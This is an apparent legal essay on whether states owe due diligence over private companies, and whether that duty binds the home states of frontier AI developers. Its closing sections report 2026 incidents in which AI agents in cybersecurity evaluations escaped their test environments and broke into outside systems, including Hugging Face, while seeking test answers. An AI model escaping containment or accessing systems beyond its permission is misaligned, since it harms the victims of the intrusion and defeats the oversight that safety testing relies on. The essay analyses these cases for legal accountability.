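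The present rule is a clear improvement on that record, since it makes a report public unless its author objects. Extending the rule to the country review reports would do little to reduce candour, because every group has already agreed on the wording and the country concerned has had a chance to comment. It would also let a neighbouring country's parliament, or the country's own voters, ask why the same Challenge was still open three years later. The case for publishing the findings and keeping the evidence private would probably be stronger for AI, because a developer's home state would have far more commercial secrets to protect.

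## Due diligence: what a state owes for the conduct of private companies

The Basel Concordat and the Convention on Nuclear Safety apply only to those who joined them. Due diligence belongs mainly to customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow because they accept them as legally binding. A state can therefore owe other states a duty to take care in overseeing a private industry, even if it has signed no agreement about that industry, and it may have to pay compensation if it falls short. It is difficult to say how much care the state owes. Courts have worked this out mostly for factories and mines, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers every kind of harm.

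### When a company's act counts as the state's own

A state is not normally responsible for what private people and companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international rules, set out the exceptions in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat several of them as customary law.

Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of ministries, courts and police is always attributable. A company's conduct is attributable if the law has given the company governmental powers and it is using them (Article 5), as when a private firm runs a prison. It is also attributable if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or if the state later acknowledges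 the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

Each exception is narrow. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has interpreted control to mean effective control of the particular operation in which the law was broken. The Commission's commentary adds that owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's conduct. A government that only licenses a company or buys its products has less control than an owner.

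The ICJ's 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran shows how attribution differs from due diligence. Militants stormed the embassy in November 1979, and the Court found that they had at first acted on their own, so the attack was not attributable to Iran. The occupation became Iran's act only when Iran's leaders approved it and decided to keep the hostages. But the Court also held Iran responsible for doing nothing to protect the embassy in the first days, because Iranian officials had known it was in danger and had the means to act.

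### From the *Alabama* to the pulp mills

This reasoning is much older than the Articles. Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister who leads the Commission's current work on due diligence, traces it in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) to the nineteenth century and the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. Britain was neutral, and American diplomats warned it what the ship was for, but officials did not stop the ship before it sailed, and it captured dozens of merchant ships.

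An 1871 treaty between Britain and the United States made due diligence the test of whether Britain had met its duties as a neutral. The arbitrators held that it had not, and Britain paid $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other ships. The arbitrators also rejected Britain's argument that its law had given the government too little power to act. A state that fails to control a company therefore cannot defend itself by citing gaps in its own laws.

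The environmental form of the duty comes from a dispute over a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set limits on the smelter's emissions.

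*The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) traces the general duty to prevent cross-border harm to Trail Smelter, as lawyers commonly do. But the case is a slightly awkward precedent for due diligence. Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for proven damage, so the tribunal never had to decide whether Canadian officials had been careless. The tribunal also ordered compensation for any later damage, even if the smelter kept to the limits, which resembles an obligation of result.

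The Corfu Channel case made a state's knowledge part of the due diligence test. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states, and that Albania should have warned the ships.

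The Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But it let Britain rely on indirect evidence, because a foreign government can seldom collect evidence inside another state's territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts concluded that its lookouts would have seen the minelayers. The Court inferred from this that Albania had known. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, a debt the two countries did not settle until the 1990s.

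In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Uruguay had authorised two foreign companies to build pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, which feared pollution. A treaty obliged both states to protect the river. The ICJ held that this duty required them to adopt suitable rules and exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including by monitoring private operators. It added that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment before any industrial project that may do significant harm across a border.

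Argentina won only part of its case. Uruguay had broken the treaty's procedural rules by authorising the mills before it informed the joint river commission. But Argentina did not prove that the one working mill had caused unlawful pollution, or that Uruguay had regulated it carelessly. The mill stayed open, and the Court's finding of a procedural breach was Argentina's only remedy. It is much harder for outsiders to prove that a government regulated badly than that it skipped a notification.

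### The 2001 articles on prevention

The Commission's Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, also adopted in 2001, set out a procedure for carrying out such duties. They cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". The risk may be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk.

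Nobody may begin such an activity without that state's authorisation, and the state must first assess the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it, give them the relevant information and wait up to six months for their reply. The governments then consult on preventive measures, weighing the size of the risk against the value of the activity and the cost of prevention. If they cannot agree, the state may still let the activity proceed, but must take the other countries' interests into account.

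The state may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but it must still cooperate in good faith. This exception could cover much of what a neighbouring state most wants to know about an advanced industry.

The procedure gives a foreign government something to invoke before any damage occurs. However, states have never turned the prevention articles into a treaty. The ICJ's judgments support some parts, such as the basic duty of prevention and the impact assessment, but the six-month wait is better understood as the Commission's proposal.

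### How much care is enough

A government has to guard only against risks it could foresee. The Commission's commentary on the prevention articles sets the test as what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government can't avoid its duty by refusing to look. It must also do more as its knowledge becomes more specific. General rules and routine inspections might be enough until a ministry learns of a leak at a particular factory, but then it has to act on that leak.

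Courts also consider what the government was capable of doing. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), an Argentine member of the Commission, argued that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know. A government with its own laboratories could hardly claim not to know about a danger that those laboratories could have found. He also wanted the Commission to take account of poorer states' limited means, but without making the duty depend entirely on those means. The commentary sets some vigilance and monitoring as the minimum for every government.

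The more dangerous an activity is, the more care a state owes. The commentary calls for a much higher standard of policymaking and much more vigorous enforcement for activities it classes as ultra-hazardous. This is sensible, but it leaves a good deal to judgement. A court can rule that routine inspections were inadequate for an unusually dangerous plant, even though the government may have had no way of knowing in advance how many would have been enough.

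### Nauru asks what sponsorship could cost

The closest precedent for a state that vouches for a company comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, grants contracts to explore it. To get one, a private company needs a sponsoring state, normally the state of its nationality. If another state or its nationals control the company, that state may have to sponsor it too.

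In 2008 Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsored an application to the International Seabed Authority by the company Nauru Ocean Resources. Nauru had assumed it could limit its liability, but later worried that an accident might leave it owing more than the country possessed. In March 2010 it proposed that the Authority seek an advisory opinion. The Authority's Council rewrote Nauru's questions in more abstract terms and sent them to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Chamber's eleven judges answered unanimously in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

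The Convention on the Law of the Sea gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their companies follow its rules. The Chamber read this as an obligation of conduct, which requires a state "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" to secure compliance. The words could also have been read as requiring Nauru to guarantee compliance, but the Chamber found support for its reading in the French and Spanish texts, whose verbs *veiller* and *velar* suggest watching over something.

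The Chamber saw this as a middle course. It thought holding a state liable for every violation by a company would be unreasonable, but letting the state rely on the rule that private conduct is not its own would be equally unsatisfactory.

How much the sponsor must do depends on the activity, and mining generally requires more care than exploration. The required level of care can also change as new scientific knowledge shows that earlier precautions are inadequate. When scientific evidence is incomplete but there are plausible signs of danger, the sponsor must act on them. The Chamber considered this precautionary approach an integral part of due diligence, so a sponsor may be in breach if it waits for proof.

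Sponsoring states also have some direct obligations. For example, they must help the Authority control mining and make sure that people harmed by pollution can seek compensation in their courts. A state that breaches a direct obligation cannot escape liability by showing that it regulated the company well.

The Chamber gave developing countries no general concession. It feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter regulation, and it warned against sponsoring states "of convenience". Bank supervisors had the same worry about lightly regulated financial centres. A state's scientific and technical capability could still affect what the precautionary approach required of it, but poverty did not change the basic duty to supervise or the rules on liability.

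### The sponsor's defence and the unpaid damage

A sponsoring state is not liable for damage caused by its company if it has adopted laws and taken administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. The Chamber left the choice of measures to each state, but they must be reasonable and not arbitrary. The state must keep them in force throughout the company's contract and review them so that they meet current standards. Its environmental rules may be stricter than the Authority's but not weaker. Laws alone may not be enough, in which case the state also needs officials who actively supervise the company.

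A private agreement between the state and the company is not enough. The Chamber pointed out that such an agreement might be secret, which would make it hard for outsiders to check whether the state had met its obligations, and that only the company could enforce it against the state. A government that relied on an AI company's voluntary promises would face much the same objections.

If damage occurs, a claimant must prove that the state failed in its duty and that this failure caused the damage. The Chamber would not presume the causal link. Suppose a mining company does damage of 100 and has only 30 to pay for it:

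| What the sponsoring state did | Company pays | State pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| It supervised the company properly | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| It failed to supervise, and the failure caused all the damage | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| It failed to supervise, but nobody can prove that the failure caused the damage | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Some governments had argued that the sponsoring state should cover whatever the company could not pay. The Chamber rejected this, and held that customary law did not make the state liable for the shortfall either. It suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for such cases. The Chamber was probably right on the text, since a defence for careful states would mean little if they had to pay anyway. But the shortfall will be largest, and victims will most need someone else to pay, when a thinly funded company does very great damage.

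The need to prove causation may protect states more than the due diligence defence does, even when they were careless. A claimant has to show that better regulation would have prevented the harm. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although the killings were not attributable to Serbia. It awarded no compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have prevented the killings.

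Still, ITLOS accepted that a sponsor that neglects its duty breaches customary international law even if no damage follows. It also thought that each party to the Convention might be entitled to claim compensation for environmental damage in the Area, because the duty to preserve that environment is owed to all. If a company has two sponsors and both are liable, a claimant can recover the full amount from either. That rule would work for a company registered in one country and run from another.

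An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but later courts have relied on this one heavily. Its main limitation as a precedent is that states sponsoring seabed mining companies enforce detailed international rules, and an international authority supervises the same companies. A sponsoring state can therefore find out fairly well what it has to ensure. Most industries have neither common rules nor such an authority, so a court would first have to decide what a reasonable government should have demanded of the company.

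### The climate opinion of July 2025

In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on climate change, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The court made clear that states owe due diligence over the private power stations, airlines and oil companies under their jurisdiction, even though most governments have never vouched for these companies as Nauru expressly did for one.

According to Ridings, the Court considered that due diligence requires states to regulate private actors. A state may be responsible if it fails to take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures to limit the quantity of emissions" from companies under its jurisdiction. That responsibility does not make the companies' emissions the state's own acts, and a claimant would have to identify what the government should have done about them.

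The Court described due diligence as a standard of conduct that varies with a state's circumstances and may change over time. Judging whether a state has met it involves considering the available scientific and technological information, the relevant international rules and standards, and the state's capabilities. But the Court insisted that the test was objective and called the standard "stringent", so a government may not simply declare its own efforts sufficient. Even the national climate targets that states choose for themselves under the Paris Agreement must be capable of contributing to the agreement's temperature goal.

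Ridings concludes that nobody can any longer dismiss due diligence as all things to all people. That is fair, but she also notes a gap. The ICJ called the standard stringent in its climate opinion, as ITLOS had in its own, but neither explained what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. Causation also remains a serious obstacle to compensation. The ICJ thought that linking one state's failure to particular damage would be harder for climate change than for local pollution, though not impossible.

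The opinion is good authority that a home state must regulate companies it has never sponsored. It is less certain how far this applies beyond environmental harm, because the Court was applying climate treaties and an established customary duty to protect the environment.

### A duty of its own, or a measure of other duties

The International Law Commission is now considering that uncertainty. It took up the subject in May 2025, after Ridings (2024) proposed it in *La diligence due en droit international*, and appointed her special rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports that the others debate. She introduced her first report on 29 June 2026, according to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). Governments began discussing the Commission's annual report in October, in the UN General Assembly's legal committee. The Commission's work is still at an early stage, and its members have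 so far debated mainly what kind of rule due diligence is.

On one view, due diligence is a duty in its own right, and a state breaches it by knowingly letting a private company violate another state's rights, whatever the company's industry. On the other view, due diligence is only a standard for judging how well a state has performed some other duty, such as preventing pollution or protecting an embassy.

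Suppose a company in state A sells a product that causes heavy losses in state B without polluting anything, and no treaty covers the product. On the first view, B can complain that A knew and did nothing. On the second, B must first identify another obligation that A owed. If there is none, A has broken no rule, however careless it was.

Ridings finds that by the early 2000s scholars generally preferred to call due diligence a standard, but that governments, in their statements on cyberspace, have since revived the older idea that it is an obligation in itself. Ireland calls it "a primary rule of international law", meaning one that a state can breach directly, and cites the Corfu Channel case. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, the African Union also relies on Corfu Channel but says the obligation operates in the context of other primary rules. The judgment can support both positions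 because the ICJ stated the duty in general terms while deciding a case about a specific violation.

The climate opinion has not ended the disagreement. The ICJ called due diligence a standard of conduct, which favours the narrower view, but it also connected the duty to protect the environment with the broader principle in Corfu Channel. The Court did not say whether it was thereby allowing for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests or confining due diligence to its role as a standard, a question Ridings (2026) raises in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*.

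In the Commission's July debate, Oyarzábal proposed starting from a broad rule that states must not allow harmful activities under their jurisdiction. The duty of prevention, with its threshold of significant harm and its impact assessments, would apply that rule to the environment, and due diligence would be the standard for judging compliance. He warned against simply extending environmental law to other fields. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already dropped a study of due diligence because it could not find a workable way to compare different fields.

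The proposal would make the terminology clearer, but it leaves open whether states have a duty to prevent harm outside environmental law. Oyarzábal acknowledged that several governments had argued in the climate case for a wider duty that covers other kinds of harm and does not require the harm to be significant. He agreed with Ridings that it was too early to take a firm position on the legal character of due diligence.

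The members also have to explain how due diligence fits with the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission had decided that fault was not a general condition of responsibility, and Ridings asks whether due diligence brings it back "through the back door". If it does, that is probably harmless, because a particular obligation can require reasonable care even though international law has no general requirement of fault. National legal systems also mix negligence and strict liability.

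The two views may also differ less in practice than they seem to. Even under Corfu Channel, B must show that the company's activity was contrary to B's rights, and Ridings says it is an open question which rights would count. Under a free-standing duty, B would not need to find a rule about the particular industry, but not every loss abroad would be a legal wrong. In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, Coco and de Souza Dias describe a patchwork of protective obligations, and object to the view that states have either a special duty of diligence in cyberspace or no duty there at all. Their approach is safer for a government bringing a claim today, because the government can rely on an existing obligation while the Commission continues its work.

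### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

States accepted a much heavier responsibility for what private companies do in outer space. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The article was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies. They agreed to admit companies if a state answered for them.

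On the usual reading, Article VI makes a private company's conduct in space attributable to the state. If a private satellite operator does something the treaty forbids, another government does not have to prove that the company followed official instructions or that its regulator was careless. Some lawyers read the article more narrowly, as a duty to supervise. The text gives them some support, because it also makes states responsible for "assuring" that national activities comply with the treaty, a phrase close to the one in the seabed opinion.

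Under the Space Liability Convention, a state must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault, but for collisions in orbit the claimant must prove fault. The risk of having to pay gives governments a strong reason to control who launches. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986, for example, required operators to get a licence and to indemnify the government against claims. A state that sponsors seabed mining has less reason to demand an indemnity, because it can protect itself from liability by passing adequate laws and supervising the company.

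States could also accept such a rule more easily for space, because in 1967 very few organisations could reach orbit, nearly all of them belonged to governments, and a launch was hard to hide. The Outer Space Treaty does not define the "appropriate" state. That mattered little then, but it can be awkward when a company is incorporated in one country, managed from another and launches from a third.

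In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, put four satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket. The American communications regulator had refused permission because it feared they would be too small to track, and the company later paid $900,000 to settle the case. On the usual reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States was responsible for the satellites even though it had forbidden them. Under the seabed rules, a state with adequate laws and enforcement would have had a defence.

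## Whether due diligence already binds the home states of AI developers

No international court has ruled on whether a state must regulate the AI companies in its territory. The older cases on smelters, pulp mills and seabed mining do suggest an argument that it must:

1. A state must take reasonable care to prevent activities in its territory from causing significant harm in other states.
2. Developing and releasing frontier AI models carries a risk of such harm.
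3. The home states of frontier developers know about the risk.
4. They have the means to reduce it.
5. A home state that fails to regulate its developers is therefore breaking international law.

The risk, the state's knowledge of it and the state's means of preventing harm are fairly easy to establish, and became easier to establish in the summer of 2026. Most of the difficulty is in the argument's opening premise, which governments accept for pollution but not for every other kind of harm, and in its conclusion, which goes further than the premises justify.

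### Does the duty cover more than pollution?

Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, takes the narrower view that due diligence is a standard that always belongs to some more specific rule. On this reading, Albania had to warn the British ships in Corfu Channel because they had a right of innocent passage, and Uruguay's duties in Pulp Mills came from a river treaty and environmental law. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ applied the Genocide Convention and expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to stop others from violating international law. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), which draws on a meeting at the London policy institute Chatham House, adds that Albania had conceded the principle about the use of its territory in Corfu Channel, so the two sides never argued over what it meant.

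But the ICJ listed that principle separately from the freedom of shipping and called both "general and well-recognized". Many governments have since relied on the court's words.

A claimant can try to avoid the dispute by finding a specific rule. The 2001 articles on prevention cover harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, which would include a disease outbreak. But if a criminal abroad makes a pathogen with a model's advice, the harm does not come from the developer's premises as smoke came from the Trail smelter. Stolen data and financial losses fit the articles even less well. Claims about biological risks have a firmer basis in Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to maintain controls that keep biological weapons and related technology from private groups. Whether an AI model counts as related technology depends partly on each state's own control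 lists.

Which state owes the duty also depends on where the activity takes place. Company D, in the earlier example, has its managers in state A but rents servers in state C. Under the 2001 articles, a state of origin is one where somebody plans or carries out a hazardous activity, so both A and C could owe the duty.

### Risk, knowledge and means

The 2001 articles count a low probability of disaster as a risk, and they cover harm that is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Other researchers disagree, and a survey of opinion does not measure the danger itself, but due diligence does not require certainty. The seabed judges said that a state must act on plausible indications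 of risk, and a worry shared by over a third of the researchers surveyed is surely a plausible indication.

Home states can hardly deny knowing in general terms that AI poses risks. The United States joined the 2024 Seoul statement on managing the risks of frontier models, and at the 2023 AI Safety Summit China's representative called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". But a state that knows of a risk only in general terms has to take only general precautions against it.

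The United States showed that it had the means to act when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. A state can also act through the companies that rent out computing power. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations, where they have any, by making these companies identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and sometimes cut off access. A state no longer has the means to control a model once its developer publishes it for anyone to download, because no government can recall the copies.

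Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that a home state must pass a particular law, because due diligence lets the state choose its own measures. California's and New York's rules on safety frameworks count in the United States' favour, since international law treats them as measures of the United States. A claimant would have to show that the country's measures as a whole fell short of what a reasonable government would do.

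It is also uncertain whether a state can breach its duty before any harm occurs. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The seabed judges thought that a negligent sponsoring state was in breach even without damage. If courts applied the genocide rule to AI, a negligent home state would break the law only when a disaster happened, so the duty would give it almost no reason to regulate beforehand.

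### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, derive a duty to regulate from the precautionary principle, without relying on a general rule about territory. Under this principle, a state may not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that the principle has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies, and that it not only permits states to act but obliges them to.

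Under the right to life, a state must protect people from dangers created by private parties as well as from its own officials, even though human rights law does not bind companies directly. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. If that duty extends to grave but uncertain threats, a state must regulate AI that might cause human extinction, whoever develops it. Courts and committees already hear human rights complaints, whereas a claimant who relied on the precautionary principle alone might find no tribunal.

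Proponents of the precautionary step themselves cite much of the authority against it. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that its reach was confined to the environment. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and in 2024 ITLOS told states to apply it to greenhouse gases. But both opinions concerned the sea, so they strengthen precaution inside environmental law without extending it to AI.

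Critics also object to the cost of regulation. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are speculative, so regulation should wait. Druzin and colleagues reply that a cost-effective measure means the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, not a compromise between safety and profit. They add that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. This is a good answer to people who want proof before any regulation, but it leaves open how much safety a government should require.

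No developer today could fully understand a model's potential adverse effects, so the suggestion that states should bar developers from marketing a model until they do goes too far. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ also refused to infer from the precautionary approach that the party carrying out an activity must prove it safe.

The right to life raises a different difficulty. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) the European Court held that the police must act when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. It would be hard to show that a disputed danger from future models meets that test. Druzin and colleagues reply that courts have required less in other settings. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court held Turkey responsible for deaths in an explosion at a rubbish tip. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International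 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, extended the duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies.

These authorities are weaker support than they first appear. Turkish officials had received an expert report about the danger at that particular tip. The Committee endorsed precaution for environmental threats, not for technology in general. Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered a threat to islanders from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could make the same argument about AI while it still had time to act.

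Victims abroad face a further obstacle, because courts and states disagree about whether a state's human rights duties extend to people outside its territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused it began inside the state's territory. The European Court of Human Rights declined to extend its jurisdiction that way in a 2024 climate case. The United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and it has long maintained that the UN covenant does not protect people outside its territory. China has not ratified the covenant. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state, but customary law does not give foreign victims a court where they can bring a claim.

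The UN human rights office has supported part of their case. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises a 2026 report in which the office calls on states to regulate private AI developers and to consider precaution in high-risk fields. However, the office was thinking of policing, borders, welfare and the military, and its reports do not bind governments.

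### What states have accepted in cyberspace

Cyberspace is the closest test case, because the harm often starts with private people, passes through private computers and has nothing to do with pollution. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" by digital means. The group described this as a voluntary norm, and the General Assembly endorsed its report.

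A second group explained in 2021 what "knowingly" meant, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A state has knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful activity or if somebody has notified it in good faith. It should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but need not monitor everything on networks in its territory.

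This standard would require little of an AI developer's home state. A government that never inspected its developers would rarely discover an intrusion itself, so a foreign victim would have to notice it, trace it and report it while it was still going on. Environmental law is stricter because it requires the state to assess dangerous projects before they begin.

The norm's wording also fits companies poorly. Most rules of international law bind only states, so a private company's hacking is not normally an "internationally wrongful act", although the experts clearly meant the norm to cover private hackers. One way around this is to ask whether the act would have been unlawful if the state had done it.

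By 2023 more than 25 governments had gone beyond the voluntary norm and described due diligence in cyberspace as legally binding, according to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*, which lists Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland among them. Most of these governments cite Corfu Channel. Only Costa Rica and Norway also invoke the rule against transboundary harm, the one that would most clearly require precautions.

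Other states have rejected or doubted a binding rule. Argentina told a UN working group in 2020 that "there is no obligation of due diligence when it comes to cybersecurity". Israel says due diligence does not "at this point in time" amount to a binding rule for cyberspace, and New Zealand is "not yet convinced" that one exists. The United States "has not identified the State practice" needed to support a general obligation, or the necessary belief among states that the law requires that practice. Britain argues that states would not have called the norm non-binding if a customary rule already existed. Canada reserved its position.

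Kenny gives great weight to the agreed UN texts and regards claims that due diligence is already binding as proposals for new law. Those who think it is binding can answer that governments may adopt a voluntary norm without giving up a legal duty they already owe. I don't find the state practice on either side decisive, though for AI it matters a good deal which states doubt the rule.

The United States, home to most frontier developers, can claim not to be bound by a customary rule if it consistently objected while the rule was forming. France, the home of Mistral, has accepted a binding duty of due diligence over hacking. China is not listed among the states that accept this duty or those that reject it. States have argued about due diligence over hacking for more than a decade but have hardly discussed it for AI, so it would be surprising if they owed more care over AI.

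### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves) escaped an OpenAI test environment that was meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the agents were looking for answers to the test. No employee told them to attack anyone. The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials.

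OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, traced the intrusion to its own agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission, in the earliest cases in April. A misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the test machines online, although the models had been told that the machines were offline. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

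In early August, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that more AI agents had escaped their tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The institute is part of the British government, so if it was running the test itself, its conduct would be attributable to Britain. A foreign victim would then not need to rely on due diligence to connect the state with the act.

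Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies a victim outside the United States in its account. To test the law, suppose that one victim was a Norwegian software company. Norway is a convenient choice because it accepts both a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace and the rule against transboundary harm.

### What the United States knew and could have required

Norway could not attribute the intrusion to the United States, because both developers were running private tests without government instructions. Norway would instead have to show that American officials had failed to take due care.

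Under the 2021 account of knowledge, a claim against the United States would probably fail. What OpenAI's staff saw in May does not count as the government's knowledge. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was following the incident, and *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported the same day that the FBI had declined to comment. Neither report establishes what officials knew earlier. By 23 July OpenAI had begun to shut down its tests, and Anthropic stopped its own that day.

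Norway would have a stronger case under the environmental test, which depends on what a well-informed government ought to have known. Developers ran these safety tests because they expected their models to be good at hacking, and the US government had begun testing some frontier models in 2024, so it could foresee that such a model might do damage. It is harder to argue that the government should have foreseen damage from a safety test, when two of the most experienced developers had not. Anthropic conceded that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk".

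Still, the government could have required developers to take ordinary precautions, such as checking that test machines were offline, monitoring tests as they ran and promptly reporting any unauthorised access. A duty to report might have mattered most, since OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the new state AI laws arguably did not require even the Hugging Face incident to be reported. If federal agencies also lacked the power to demand a report, that would not excuse the United States under international law, because the *Alabama* arbitrators refused to accept gaps in domestic law as a defence.

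The United States probably did not breach its duty by failing to prevent these intrusions. Norway's better complaint would be that the United States had no reliable way of learning about them.

The answer changes after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic's intrusions came first, in April, but nobody knew about them, so the July date is the one that matters legally. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures did not prove an industry pattern but did make the risk "no longer hypothetical". In August, former officials warned that federal networks could suffer similar breaches (DiMolfetta 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*).

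Suppose the Norwegian company suffered its intrusion in November instead. The United States could no longer say that nobody had imagined such an accident. Within weeks it could have told every frontier developer to search its records, as Anthropic had done voluntarily, and to report what it found. New legislation could reasonably take longer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would introduce incident reports and independent audits, but it would give no protection until it passed. The promises that developers made at the White House in September would not be enough under the seabed judges' reasoning. Other authorities have treated the matter as urgent. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and the European Commission may open formal investigations in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

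Norway could also strengthen its position by writing to the US government. Under the 2021 account, notice in good faith gives a state knowledge of an intrusion that is under way. A letter about the general danger would not count as such notice, but it would make it difficult for the United States to deny later that the danger was foreseeable.

### Proof, causation and compensation

The Norwegian company could not bring an international claim itself, but Norway could bring one on its behalf, normally only after the company had tried the American courts. If the agents had entered a Norwegian ministry's systems, Norway could claim directly for its own injury. Such an intrusion is plausible, given the disclosure reported in September in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

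Norway would struggle to find a court to hear a claim against the United States or China. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Norway would need a treaty covering the dispute or a special agreement like those behind the *Alabama* and Trail Smelter arbitrations. Norwegian courts could not help, because one state's courts do not normally judge how another state regulates its industries. The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without either state's consent, as it did on climate change, but the Court does not award damages in advisory opinions.

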